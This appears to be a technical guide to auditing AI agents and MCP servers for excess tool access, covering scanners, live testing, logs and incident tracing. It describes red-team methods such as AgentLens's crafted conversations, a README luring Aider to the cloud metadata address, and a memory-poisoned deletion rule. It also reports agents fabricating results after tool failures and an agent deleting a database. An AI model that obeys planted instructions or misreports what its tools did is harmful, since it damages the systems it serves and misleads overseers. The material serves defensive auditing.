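A static analyser first finds the tools. It parses the code into a syntax tree, a structured representation of the program, and looks for known ways of registering a tool, such as the `@tool` line. This gives it a list of the functions the model can call and the arguments the model writes. If the developer had registered a whole class in one call, an analyser that doesn't recognise that call might treat `print_label` as ordinary code.

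The next step is taint analysis, in which the analyser marks every value an outsider could influence as tainted and follows it through the program. It reports a finding if a tainted value reaches a dangerous operation (a sink) without passing through code that makes it safe (a sanitiser).

| Step in the program | What the analyser records |
|---|---|
| The model supplies `number` and `printer` | Both are tainted |
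| `int(number)` goes into `path` | `path` is clean, because `int()` returns only a whole number |
| `printer` goes into `command` | `command` is tainted |
| The shell runs `command` | A tainted value has reached a sink |

The analyser also reads settings files. The warehouse assistant might have this one, which starts an MCP server for label files:

```json
{"mcpServers": {"labels": {
    "command": "npx",
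    "args": ["-y", "file-server", "/"],
    "env": {"DB_PASSWORD": "..."}}}}
```

The single slash gives the server access to the whole disk, although it needs only the `labels` folder. The file also contains a database password, which a file server probably doesn't need, and doesn't pin the package to a specific version.

Finally, the analyser ranks its findings, usually by how much harm each could do and how likely it is to be real. The shell command should come first here. The developer can fix it by running `lp` without a shell and accepting only the names of the warehouse's own printers.

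### Agent Audit

*AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents an open-source analyser that works in a similar way. The analyser applies 57 rules to Python code and settings files. Its four scanners check for dangerous data flows, exposed credentials, risky MCP settings and excessive system privileges, such as permission to run administrator commands without a password. It recognises 12 ways of registering a tool and nine formats of MCP settings file. The rules for MCP settings files include checks for broad disk access, unverified servers, secrets in environment variables and missing authentication.

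Agent Audit gives each finding a confidence score between 0 and 1. A finding inside a tool starts at 0.90 and one in an ordinary function at 0.55. A sanitiser multiplies the score by 0.20. Before any of the tool's other adjustments, `print_label` would score as follows:

| Version of the code | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 0.90 | Warning (0.60 or more) |
| The same code in a function that isn't a tool | 0.55 | Information (0.30 or more) |
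| As a tool, with a sanitiser | 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18 | Suppressed |

A fourth rank, for findings that need immediate action, starts at 0.92.

Agent Audit lists `isinstance()`, which checks a value's type, as a sanitiser. It is a poor choice for text, because a malicious printer name is still text and would pass the check. Adding `isinstance(printer, str)` could therefore suppress the finding without fixing the flaw, so the suppressed findings are worth reading at least once.

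Agent Audit also tracks values only within a single function. If the developer moved the last line of `print_label` into a helper, the analyser would no longer connect that line to the tool. It might still report the helper, because it treats every function's parameters as tainted, but probably with the lower starting score.

Zhang and colleagues tested Agent Audit on a benchmark they built, with 22 samples containing 42 known flaws. They compared it with Semgrep and Bandit, two general-purpose security analysers:

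| Analyser | Found | Missed | False alarms | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit | 40 | 2 | 6 | 95.2% |
| Semgrep | 10 | 32 | 0 | 23.8% |
| Bandit | 11 | 26 | 0 | 29.7% |

Bandit's results add up to 37 flaws, not 42. Measured against all 42, its share would be 26.2%.

The benchmark favours Agent Audit because the same team wrote the rules and chose the samples. Of the 42 flaws, 22 involve MCP settings or exposed credentials, and Semgrep found only one of those. It found nine of the other 20, so the gap between the two tools is much narrower for flaws in ordinary code.

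Agent Audit scanned about 22,000 lines of Python in 0.87 seconds, which is fast enough to run on every proposed change. It can also compare results with an earlier scan, so a team can start using it without first dealing with every old finding. It is much less useful for JavaScript and TypeScript, where it only searches for patterns in the text.

### What AgentLens gains by running the agent

Agent Audit did much worse on two real projects. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, ran it on LangFlow and could confirm none of its findings, which included dummy keys in test files reported as exposed credentials. On Aider, a coding agent, they confirmed three findings among many false alarms. Lv and colleagues were promoting a rival tool, but such false alarms are a familiar problem with static analysis.

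The AgentLens tool begins with static analysis, then runs the agent to check the possible problems it found. It builds a graph from the agent's source code, settings, prompts, tool definitions and permissions. Each node is a component, such as a tool or a memory store. Each edge shows that one component calls another, passes data to it or controls whether it runs.

AgentLens then attaches possible weaknesses and guardrails to the nodes. It finds possible weaknesses by checking public vulnerability databases and having Claude Code search the code. Guardrails are the agent's own defences, such as input checks and requests for the user's approval.

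The next step is to look for paths through the graph from a place where outside text enters to a dangerous operation. AgentLens drops any path that lies wholly inside another and keeps only one of each group with the same start, end and weaknesses. It can rank the remaining paths with a formula:

priority = 0.7 × severity − 0.3 × length

Severity and path length are each scaled so that the largest value is 1. A path with the highest severity and half the greatest length scores 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55. Longer paths lose points because more steps have to succeed. Lv and colleagues tested every path, so the ranking didn't affect their results, but a team with less time could start with the highest-scoring paths.

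For each path, a language model writes a conversation of up to five turns that should lead the agent to the dangerous operation. AgentLens runs this conversation against a test copy of the agent with its guardrails in place, then checks for a violation that the researchers defined beforehand. Security experts reviewed the results for five open-source coding agents:

| Agent | Components with possible weaknesses | Paths tested | Confirmed flaws |
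|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 60 | 19 | 8 |
| MetaGPT | 83 | 12 | 6 |
| Goose | 303 | 12 | 12 |
| Cline | 58 | 16 | 8 |
| Roo-Code | 31 | 11 | 10 |
| Total | 535 | 70 | 44 |

The number of suspicious components predicted the number of confirmed flaws very poorly. Goose had almost ten times as many suspicious components as Roo-Code but only two more confirmed flaws. A developer who received only the static results would have had 535 places to examine, with no indication of which mattered.

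Aider asks the user to confirm before it fetches a web address, but it doesn't check whether the address is internal. Reading the code could reveal the missing check, but running the agent confirmed that the approval step didn't make up for it. In the test, a project's README file presented the cloud metadata address as a source of documentation, and Aider requested it.

The test shows that Aider could reach that address, and probably nobody had decided that a coding agent needed it. It doesn't show that a stranger could easily cause the request, because the simulated user had also asked Aider to fetch the address. Two of the other published flaws are similar. MetaGPT could read files outside its workspace, and Roo-Code could apply patches outside its own. Others have less to do with excess access, such as one in which a malicious coding standard made an agent write unsafe database code.

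Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in these five agents, so confirming the ones AgentLens found doesn't reveal how many it missed. Lv and colleagues therefore also tested it on 20 publicly known flaws in OpenClaw. It found 15, with no false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6, the model AgentLens used, was also tried three times on its own. It found no flaws in one attempt and two in each of the others, so remembering public reports doesn't explain AgentLens's result.

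AgentLens also found more flaws than AgentFuzz, an earlier tool that tries to trigger them with a single prompt. AgentLens confirmed 11 flaws on LangFlow and eight on Aider, while AgentFuzz confirmed three on LangFlow and none on Aider.

The main drawbacks of AgentLens are that it took about 40 minutes per agent and needs a working test copy. A team could sensibly run a fast analyser on every change and something like AgentLens before a major release.

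### How far scanners agree

A team that connects to other people's MCP servers may prefer a scanner built for them, but these vary a great deal. Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, compared their own scanner with two others. They used 130 servers with known flaws and 130 in which two experts had found none of the flaws the study covered:

| Scanner | Flawed servers missed | Sound servers flagged |
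|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 7.7% | 0% |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 63.8% | 43.1% |
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | 73.1% | 24.6% |

Cisco's scanner relied on a language model that read the tools' descriptions but not their code, so it flagged powerful tools that had no faults and missed faults visible only in the code. VIPER-MCP traces the arguments a model passes to a tool through the code, including from one function to another, and then runs an agent to confirm each suspected fault.

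The comparison may favor VIPER-MCP. Only 63 of the flawed servers came from earlier public records. VIPER-MCP had probably already found the flaws in the other 67, because its own discoveries had received the same number of CVE entries. If all ten of its misses were among the 63, it missed about 16% of them, which is still far better than its rivals.

Chen, An and colleagues (2026) evaluated scanners on a larger scale in *Rethinking MCP Security*, using 64,611 servers. Existing scanners reported 96.89% of the servers as risky, which gives an auditor almost no help in deciding where to look. Fewer than half of the alerts in a hand-checked sample were correct, and the scanners' results were inconsistent with one another.

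Researchers have measured disagreement between scanners more precisely for agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that add abilities to an agent. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but only 33 were flagged by all five. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, no pair scored above 0.082.

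Some disagreement is reasonable because the scanners look for different things. A malware scanner, for example, isn't designed to flag a careless shell command. But *After the Party* (2026) also compared three scanners with a separate reference judgment, and the best found only 61% of the skills that deserved a flag. An estimated 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged deserved a flag. A clean result from one scanner, or even from three, is therefore weak evidence that a skill is safe.

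Scanners can also miss the fault that matters most for accidental exposure, a tool that does something its description doesn't mention. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) tested scanners on 197 real examples of tools whose code and description didn't match. One scanner, MCP-Shield, caught 21 of them. It wasn't designed to compare code with descriptions, so a team shouldn't assume that a general security scan does so.

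### Scanning thousands of MCP servers

Static analysis can cover an entire catalogue of servers. Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 servers in the public MCP registry without running or contacting any of them. The scanner searched for patterns in the text, and Kraishan checked a sample of its alerts by hand. Multiplying the share of servers flagged by the share of alerts that were correct gives a better estimate of how common each problem is:

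| Problem | Servers flagged | Alerts that were correct | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network access without a login | 9.57% | 71% | 6.83% |
| Dependency with no fixed version | 2.96% | 93% | 2.75% |
| Permissions broader than needed | 0.88% | 24% | 0.21% |
| Model's text can reach a shell | 1.06% | 17% | 0.18% |

Simple patterns worked well when a single line of code revealed the problem, such as a missing version number, but badly when the danger depended on what the program later did with a value. Kraishan therefore suggests letting the reliable patterns block a build and using data-flow analysis to confirm matches from the others before anyone spends time on them.

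The estimate for missing logins is probably too low. The patterns match lines that turn authentication off, accept requests from any website or listen on every network interface, but a server whose developer never wrote a login check may contain no such line. This could partly explain why the estimate is so far below the 40.55% that Zhou and colleagues found among live remote servers, although Kraishan's count also includes many servers that only run locally.

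For a team choosing between servers, unannounced changes to a server's registry entry are a better guide to risk than its popularity. Kraishan found that servers with such changes had nearly three times the odds of a serious finding, while GitHub stars had almost no relationship to the number of findings.

Language models can read far more code than people can, but they also produce many false alarms. For Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, an agent based on Google's Gemini examined about 19,000 MCP repositories and reported 17,558 flaws. After a second agent removed the obvious errors, a third checked a random sample of 2,287 of the remaining reports and kept 438. Human reviewers confirmed only 93 of those, about 4% of the sample. They didn't check the reports that the third agent rejected, so some of those may also have been real flaws. Newer models would probably do better than these.

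The results of these surveys depend heavily on what counts as a finding. The security company Island found at least one concern in 49% of 33,563 server builds, but didn't classify the matches as confirmed vulnerabilities (Mitchell, 2026, *Island flags security concerns in nearly half of MCP servers*). Sun and colleagues counted only flaws they had triggered by running an agent, and found 106 in 39,884 repositories. Their figure is a minimum, since VIPER-MCP looks for only three classes of flaw.

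### Ten misconfigurations in Copilot Studio

Code scanners are little help with agents that employees build in Copilot Studio, since these agents often have no source code of their own. Their settings are in Microsoft's records, which an administrator can search across the whole organisation. In February 2026, Microsoft published ten common misconfigurations with ready-made queries for finding them. Not all of them are accidental exposure in the sense used here:

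| Misconfiguration | What the queries find | Accidental exposure? |
|---|---|---|
| Too many people can use the agent | Agents shared with the whole organisation or with several | No, it adds users but gives the model no new access |
| Users don't have to sign in | Agents that require no authentication | No, this also adds only users |
| The agent sends its own web requests | Requests to services that have a ready-made connector, to unencrypted addresses or to unusual ports | Yes, if someone left them in after a test |
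| The agent can email data out | Emails with inputs the model writes, or with outside recipients | Yes, if the task needs only fixed recipients |
| Nobody uses the agent, tool or connection | Published agents idle for 30 days, drafts unchanged for 30 days, and unused actions and connections | Often, because no current task needs the access |
| Tools use the maker's credentials | Published agents and MCP tools with this setting | Yes, if the maker has more access than the task needs |
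| The agent contains a password or key | Text that looks like a credential | Yes, if the credential allows more than the task needs |
| The agent has MCP tools | Every agent with an MCP tool | Only if nobody chose the tool, for example because it came with a copied agent |
| The agent has no instructions | Published agents whose model chooses tools without written guidance | No, this affects behaviour, not access |
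| The owner has left | Agents whose owners have disabled accounts | Not by itself, but nobody may know what access the agent was meant to have |

One agent can have several of these problems. Microsoft's example is a help desk agent that reads an internal database through an MCP tool and doesn't require users to sign in. It has more than half of the ten problems.

Microsoft's query for risky emails, reproduced in *Copilot Studio AI Agents*, shows how the searches work. In slightly shortened form:

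```text
AIAgentsInfo
| summarize arg_max(Timestamp, *) by AIAgentId    // latest record of each agent
| where AgentStatus != "Deleted"
| where IsGenerativeOrchestrationEnabled          // the model chooses the tools
| mvexpand Action = AgentToolsDetails             // one row for each tool
| extend OperationId = tostring(Action.action.operationId)
| where OperationId == "SendEmailV2"              // keep tools that send email
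| where isempty(Action.inputs)                    // the maker fixed no values
```

If a maker fixes the subject but lets the model choose the recipient, the inputs are no longer empty, so the last line apparently makes the query miss an agent that can still send data to anyone. An auditor who cares about recipients should check the recipient field specifically.

An administrator also has to check that the queries are searching the right data. Microsoft has since replaced the `AIAgentsInfo` table with `AgentsInfo`, so saved copies of the February queries may need changes. The new table stores several records of each agent over time, and a query that doesn't select the latest could report a problem somebody has already fixed. Microsoft also warns that queries on the older table return nothing if the organisation hasn't deployed the services that fill it. Before trusting an empty result, the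 administrator should list all agents and check that the number looks right.

Microsoft recommends handling the findings by first asking each agent's owner whether the behaviour is intentional and whether the business still needs it. Whatever the owner confirms belongs in the approved tool list.

### What code and settings can't show

A scanner can identify a dangerous tool but can't tell whether anyone meant the agent to have it. Cankurt, in *MCP Server Security Audit 2026*, ran three scanners on 33 servers. Pattern matching produced 27 alerts, of which only six were genuine concerns. Nine of the alerts were about a single server for controlling a web browser, flagged for taking screenshots, running scripts and opening pages, which are its intended functions.

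VIPER-MCP avoids such alerts by ignoring tools that developers built to perform privileged operations. This makes sense in a search for coding errors, but it would also miss a `run_sql` tool that somebody left connected by mistake. Taint analysis also finds nothing when an unintended tool's code has no flaws, which may be true of `refund_order`, the tool that the shop's support assistant could run without anyone's approval.

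The approved tool list supplies the missing information, so an auditor needs both the comparison and the scan.

The running system may also differ from the code. Padilla points out that servers in production can run a different version, sit behind a wrapper (extra code that handles requests before they reach the program) or have settings that an operator applied later. The shop's developer might fix `print_label` in the repository while the warehouse still runs last month's release. A scanner might report that a server has no login even though a wrapper checks every caller. Missing a real exposure is more dangerous than raising a false alarm like this one. If the code reads its network address from an environment variable, the scan may find no problem even though the production setting could open the server to the internet.

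A team can narrow this gap by scanning the finished package it will deploy, including its dependencies, together with the production settings. The scan won't cover a firewall rule or database permission that somebody changes afterwards.

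## Testing the running system and checking past use

Suppose the shop's auditor has compared the tool lists, scanned the code and fixed every problem they found, but last week a colleague opened a port on the order server so that a supplier could connect. To find such a change, the auditor has to test the running system. The auditor can then check the logs to see whether anyone used an exposure while it lasted.

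The auditor can test from three positions, which answer different questions:

| Where the test starts | What it proves if it gets through | What stays open if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the company, without a credential | A stranger can use the server | Other addresses, and callers who have some credential |
| The machine where the agent runs | The agent's process can reach that file or address | Routes the test didn't try |
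| The model | A user can get the model to make the call, and the dispatcher runs it | Nearly everything, because the model may simply have declined |

### From outside

The auditor first needs the addresses of the company's servers, including forgotten ones. Censys and similar firms scan the internet, and the auditor can search their results for the company's domain names, certificates and network addresses. A scan of network addresses alone would have missed 38.5% of the MCP services in Censys' April data, because they answered only requests that gave the right host name.

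The auditor then sends `tools/list` to each server without a credential, using a connection outside the company, such as a phone's mobile data. If a server returns its tools, outsiders can at least see what it offers, even if its documentation describes it as restricted. An authentication error is the correct result. A timeout is harder to interpret, because the server may be temporarily off or may block only that network.

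A server may restrict one type of request but not another, so the auditor should also send a `tools/call` for something harmless, such as `look_up_order` with a dummy order number. It is worth repeating both requests with the weakest credential the company issues. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-49291* describes a server, `mcp-memory-service`, that checked callers only for read permission. A read-only token could therefore write and delete memories through `tools/call`, even though the server's ordinary web interface checked for write permission. A test without credentials would probably have missed this flaw.

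### From the agent's machine

Padilla left local servers out of the July survey because nothing outside the machine can reach them. They still run under the user's account, with access to the user's files and environment variables. To find out what such a process can reach, the auditor runs a small program in its place:

```python
import os, socket

for path in ["/home/dana", "/data/orders.csv", "/var/run/docker.sock"]:
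    print(path, "read:", os.access(path, os.R_OK),
                "write:", os.access(path, os.W_OK))

print(sorted(os.environ))             # names only, never the values

for host, port in [("127.0.0.1", 8000),         # a local service
                   ("169.254.169.254", 80),     # cloud metadata
                   ("example.com", 443)]:       # the internet
    try:
        socket.create_connection((host, port), timeout=2).close()
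        print(host, port, "reachable")
    except OSError:
        print(host, port, "not reachable")
```

The program changes nothing. It checks through the operating system whether it could read or write each path, and it closes each connection without sending any data. It prints the names of environment variables but not their values, because the output may end up in a log.

The program has to run under the same account and in the same container as the agent, and it has to start the same way, because a program started by hand may get different environment variables. The managers' charts agent needs no network, so if the program can reach any address, the agent has more access than it needs.

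Some results need a follow-up check. The metadata address may accept a connection but not return credentials without a further step. The internet may look unreachable when the sandbox sends its traffic through a proxy, so the auditor should try the proxy too. If the program finds a credential, the auditor should look up its permissions in the system that issued it rather than try a deletion to see whether it works.

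### Through the model

The auditor runs this test on a copy of the agent with dummy data. The auditor asks the model which functions it has, then uses the names in the inventory to request functions it shouldn't have. For example, the auditor might pose as a customer and ask the model to run `refund_order` on order 4417. A tool such as AgentLens can write these conversations automatically. If the dispatcher's log shows that `refund_order` ran, a customer could use it too.

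The log matters because the model's own account of its tools is weak evidence, since it can leave some out. Embrace The Red's *MCP* reports a 2025 experiment in which Claude at first failed to write out its tool definitions, probably because it confused the text it was writing with a real tool call. Claude wrote them out after the request was reworded.

Models also make things up when a tool is missing or fails. *AgentAbstain* (2026) removed a tool needed to read a student's financial-aid application. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o used other tools instead, then reported conclusions as if they had come from the missing one. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that in 10–25% of cases where a tool failed, depending on the prompt, agents stated a value they didn't have or made up a reason for withholding it. So the shop's assistant may say it has issued a refund when it hasn't, or say it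 lacks permission when no system has checked.

Agents in that study mostly reported a failure honestly when it was explicit in the tool's response. A test copy should therefore return explicit errors, though the auditor still has to read the log.

A test may also come back clean because some model APIs steer the model towards the schemas the application supplies, so it rarely names any other tool. In *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, Iyer (2026) gave ten models prompts meant to provoke bad calls. The models called nonexistent tools three times through such an API, and 34 times when they wrote their calls as plain text for a program to parse.

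An auditor who tests through the API and sees no forbidden calls may therefore have learned nothing about the dispatcher. The exposure could appear later if the team switches to a framework that parses plain text. In the same experiment, three calls to unlisted tools got through the API, all from the two weakest models, so Iyer's argument that an API of this kind makes such calls structurally impossible is too strong.

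### What a hundred refusals show

Suppose the auditor asks for `refund_order` 100 times and the model never calls it. If the model's true rate of making the call were 3%, the chance of seeing no calls in 100 independent trials would be:

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

That is about one in 20, the usual cut-off for 95% confidence, so the test can't rule out a rate of around 3%. For larger numbers of trials, the highest rate that remains plausible is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials:

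| Trials without a call | Rate that is still plausible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

An attacker with a 3% chance of success per attempt has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble what users will write. Sending the same prompt 100 times tests only that prompt, and if the model's settings make it answer almost identically each time, the 100 trials provide little more information than one. An attacker will look for the wording that works best. In Czapla's trial, a single exclamation mark determined whether the model made the call or refused.

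### Calling the dispatcher directly

The auditor can avoid all this by leaving out the model and sending the dispatcher the call the model would have written. This check also belongs in the test copy, because a successful call issues a real refund.

```python
granted = tools_for(role="customer")
calls = {
    "look_up_order":    {"number": 4417},              # should run
    "refund_order":     {"number": 4417, "amount": 1}, # should not
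    "export_customers": {"format": "csv"},             # should not
}
for name, arguments in calls.items():
    try:
        dispatch(name, arguments, granted)
        print(name, "ran")
    except UnknownTool:
        print(name, "refused")
```

The test includes the approved tool, `look_up_order`, as a check on the test itself. If the dispatcher refuses that too, something is wrong with the test, and the other refusals aren't evidence that those functions are blocked. The arguments also have to be valid. Otherwise `refund_order` might start, stop at a missing order number and return an error that looks like a refusal.

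One test call shows whether this dispatcher runs this function in this configuration. Each different user role, setting or release needs its own test. The result doesn't show how often a model would call the function, but the shop doesn't need to know that once the dispatcher refuses the call.

Francisco Rosales tested the Kubernetes server this way, sending the delete request from the command line to a live test system with no model involved (GitHub, *GHSA-CR22-WJX7-2W6M*, 2026). According to the advisory, the server's login token controlled who could connect but not which tools they could run.

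If an agent has many servers, it may be easier to put one proxy between the host and all of them. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) used a proxy to forward every `tools/call` request and record the response. It counted a tool as executable if the tool acted on a resource without triggering an authorization prompt or an error. This is a good way to test access after a login. The auditor can log in once as a member of staff, then check whether a second caller can use the same access.

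*Applying Anthropic Primitives at Large Enterprises* (2026) describes a gateway that would pass this test. On every call, it rechecks which tools the caller is permitted to use rather than relying on the tool name the model sends. It returns "not found" if the caller requests the description of any other tool, and "forbidden" if the caller tries to run one.

### What Corvus tests

The auditor doesn't have to write every test by hand. Corvus, the open-source program that Padilla wrote for the July survey, has 34 test modules. Thirteen are static and examine only what a server declares about itself, such as its tools' descriptions and schemas. The other 21 are dynamic and send it requests. These are some of the dynamic tests:

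| Possible flaw | What Corvus sends | What it treats as a sign |
|---|---|---|
| The server runs text as a command | Arguments with characters that separate shell commands | The text in the output, an unusual delay or a revealing error |
| The server reads files it shouldn't | File paths in place of page markers and resource addresses | A response of a different length, or contents from a file |
| The server fetches internal addresses | The cloud metadata address, as a tool's argument | Metadata in the response, or a delay of over five seconds compared with a normal call |
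| The tools change without notice | `tools/list` twice, with a wait or a tool call in between | Different definitions and no notice from the server |

Corvus gives each finding a confidence score from 0 to 100, and Padilla manually checked those that scored 70 or more. This produced 68 reportable vulnerabilities from 414 servers. When the paper appeared, 19 were public and 49 were still confidential to give maintainers time to fix them.

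Padilla describes three of the public ones. The document search in `lectorium-corpus-mcp` put the user's text directly into a database query. A server called `frootai` let a user's text become part of the model's system prompt. The third, `epwforge`, had a tool that fetched any web address, including internal ones.

The evidence for `epwforge` is weaker than the paper suggests. The server took 11.9 seconds to respond when Corvus gave it the metadata address, compared with a baseline of 0.3 seconds. Padilla concludes that the server could reach the metadata service and, by implication, cloud credentials. But a metadata service normally answers in a fraction of a second, so the delay looks more like a timed-out connection. It does suggest that the server tried the address, which is itself a flaw. A test from the server's own machine would show whether anything answered.

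Padilla acknowledges that Corvus relies on indirect signs and that nobody has yet measured how many of its alerts are correct or how many flaws it misses. Padilla also notes that one person did all the checking, which leaves room for confirmation bias, and that the 226 confirmed servers Corvus didn't audit may differ in unknown ways from those it did.

Padilla advises readers to treat the modules' counts as estimates, and the paper's numbers support this. Excluding authentication, the modules flagged servers 275 times, about four times the 68 findings that became advisories. (One server can count in several categories.) Those 68 findings are much more reliable than the raw counts, though they would be more reliable still if a second person had checked them.

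### Testing other people's servers

The shop can run Corvus on a copy of its own order server without asking anyone. It would need the owner's permission to run Corvus on someone else's server, because the dynamic tests call tools. Censys avoided this problem by listing tools without calling them, so it didn't learn which ones worked.

As precautions, Padilla's tests used payloads that Padilla considered harmless, kept no data, limited the number of connections and left out attacks meant to overload a server. Padilla also told maintainers about the findings before making them public.

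These precautions mostly concern what Corvus sends, but a tool can do harm even when given a harmless argument. Corvus submits test arguments to each tool a server exposes, and its check for tools that change may call any of them. A tester who doesn't know what a tool does can't be sure that calling it won't email a customer. Padilla describes the database test as read-only because it only adds a condition that is always true. In a search, this returns extra rows, but in a deletion it could delete every row. Nothing in the paper suggests that any of this happened.

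The law on testing without permission differs between countries. In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer an offence, and a tester shouldn't assume that a missing login counts as permission. Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026) contrasts this with Portugal, which protects good-faith testing done without permission. To be protected, researchers must act only to find vulnerabilities, report them immediately, cause no harm, and delete any data within 10 days of the problem being resolved.

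Reform in the UK may not help much with tool calls. Computer Weekly reported that by May 2026 the government had announced a change to the Act as part of its National Security Bill. But Jen Ellis, an adviser to the British government, told The Record that the proposal covered only scanning for known vulnerabilities. Calling an unfamiliar tool to find out what it does probably wouldn't be covered. It is safest to get written permission from each server's owner, including the parcel company whose server the shop already uses.

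### Reading the logs

Logs can show which tools an agent has used and for whom. Each entry should record the time, the tool, its arguments, the result, the user who started the conversation and, separately, the account whose permissions the call used.

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends watching for two signs of tools with too much access. The first is an unusual argument, such as a very large payment from a tool that normally sends less than $1,000. In the shop's log, an unusual argument might be an order number that contains slashes. The second is a user with few permissions triggering a tool that needs many, such as a customer whose conversation leads to a call to `refund_order`.

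They also suggest tracking how often high-impact actions run without a recorded approval and how soon people reverse what an agent did. If staff keep cancelling returns within minutes, the agent is probably creating returns it shouldn't.

This is a position paper without measurements, so nobody knows how many false alarms these signs would produce. Unusual arguments will probably produce the most, especially during a sale. The permission check is a better place to start because you can tell whether a staff tool ran in a customer's conversation without judging what is normal.

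The auditor can also compare the log with the inventory and the approved list:

```python
called = {entry.tool for entry in log}
never_used = found.keys() - called           # candidates for removal
unapproved_use = called - approved.keys()    # investigate now
```

A tool that nobody has used for months is a candidate for removal, even if it is on the approved list, unless it is needed for a rare task such as the yearly stock count. A tool in the last group is more urgent because its exposure is confirmed.

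### Investigating past exposure

After fixing an exposure, a team still doesn't know whether anyone used it. For the flaw in Semantic Kernel's hotel search, Microsoft recommends first determining the vulnerable window, which runs from the day a team deployed an affected version to the day it installed the corrected one. These dates must come from deployment records, because code can sit in a repository for weeks before it goes live.

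The team should then search the host's records for that period. Because the flaw let an attacker run commands, they should look for programs that the agent's process started, connections it made to outside addresses, and changes that would let an attacker's program survive a restart. If anything looks suspicious, they should treat the whole machine as compromised, replace every credential the agent could reach, and investigate what data and systems the machine had access to.

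Microsoft's sample searches need editing before anyone relies on them. They cover only the last 30 days, so a team that patched in February and searches in December would miss the entire period when its agent was vulnerable. They also require some form of the name "Semantic Kernel" in the agent's command or folder. If the shop starts its agent with `python app.py` from a folder called `shop`, the searches will probably find nothing, even if the agent was attacked. The team should add the name of its own process to the searches.

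The searches look for new programs, so they suit the hotel flaw but could miss an attack through the download helper, which put a file in the Startup folder instead. A team investigating the download helper flaw should search for files the agent created, especially in the Startup folder.

The shop can use the same method for its own dispatcher. `refund_order` was exposed from the time it and the dispatcher were first live together until the repair. The auditor looks for every call to `refund_order` from a customer's conversation during that period and checks each refund against the payment records. If the logs don't go back far enough, the shop can't rule out misuse. It then seems sensible to replace any credentials an intruder could have copied, even without a sign of trouble, since this usually costs little compared with a breach.

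### Tracing a call back to its cause

Suppose the search finds that `export_customers` ran during a customer's conversation. The log may not record what led to the call. The customer may have asked for the export, or the model may have followed an instruction that somebody planted weeks earlier.

*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record meant to answer this, called Agent-BOM, after the "bill of materials" that lists a product's parts. It is a graph with two kinds of node. Some represent lasting parts of the agent, such as its model, prompts, tools and long-term memory. Others represent what happened in a particular run, such as an input, a goal, a decision or an action. The edges show how one led to another, and labels record facts such as whether a source was trusted or whether the user confirmed an action.

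An investigation has four steps. In one of the researchers' test cases, an attacker disguised a command to delete the agent's workspace as a maintenance rule. The agent saved the rule in its long-term memory and followed it in a later session:

| Step | What it found in this case |
|---|---|
| Locate the suspicious event | A tool that runs commands received a deletion command |
| Trace backward | The command came from long-term memory, where the agent had saved it from outside text |
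| Trace forward | The workspace folder was gone |
| Judge against a rule | An untrusted source had led to real damage, so this was tool misuse |

The link to the earlier session shows where the rule came from, while a log of the later session alone would have shown just an agent following its own saved rule.

Li and colleagues tested Agent-BOM on OpenClaw, running GPT-5, with four attack scenarios that together covered all ten risks in OWASP's list for agents. Agent-BOM reconstructed the chain of events in all four. This shows that the method can work, but the researchers wrote their rules for the same ten risks that they built the scenarios around. They also report no error rates, so it isn't clear how often Agent-BOM would miss an attack or flag a harmless run as an attack.

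The graph can contain only what the application records. The researchers had to add recording code inside OpenClaw to capture how it assembled its prompts. If the shop's assistant doesn't log what it reads from memory, the trace will stop there. The reasoning nodes depend on what the model wrote about its own thinking, which deserves the same caution as its answers in a test.

The larger gap for accidental exposure is in the rules, because most of them check for an untrusted or tampered source. No attacker was involved when the coding agent deleted PocketOS's database, so the ten rules might not have classified the deletion as a violation. Li and colleagues designed the rules so that others can add to them, and the shop could add one that flags any call to a tool missing from the approved list. It could then trace backward from the call to find which part of the application made the tool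 available.
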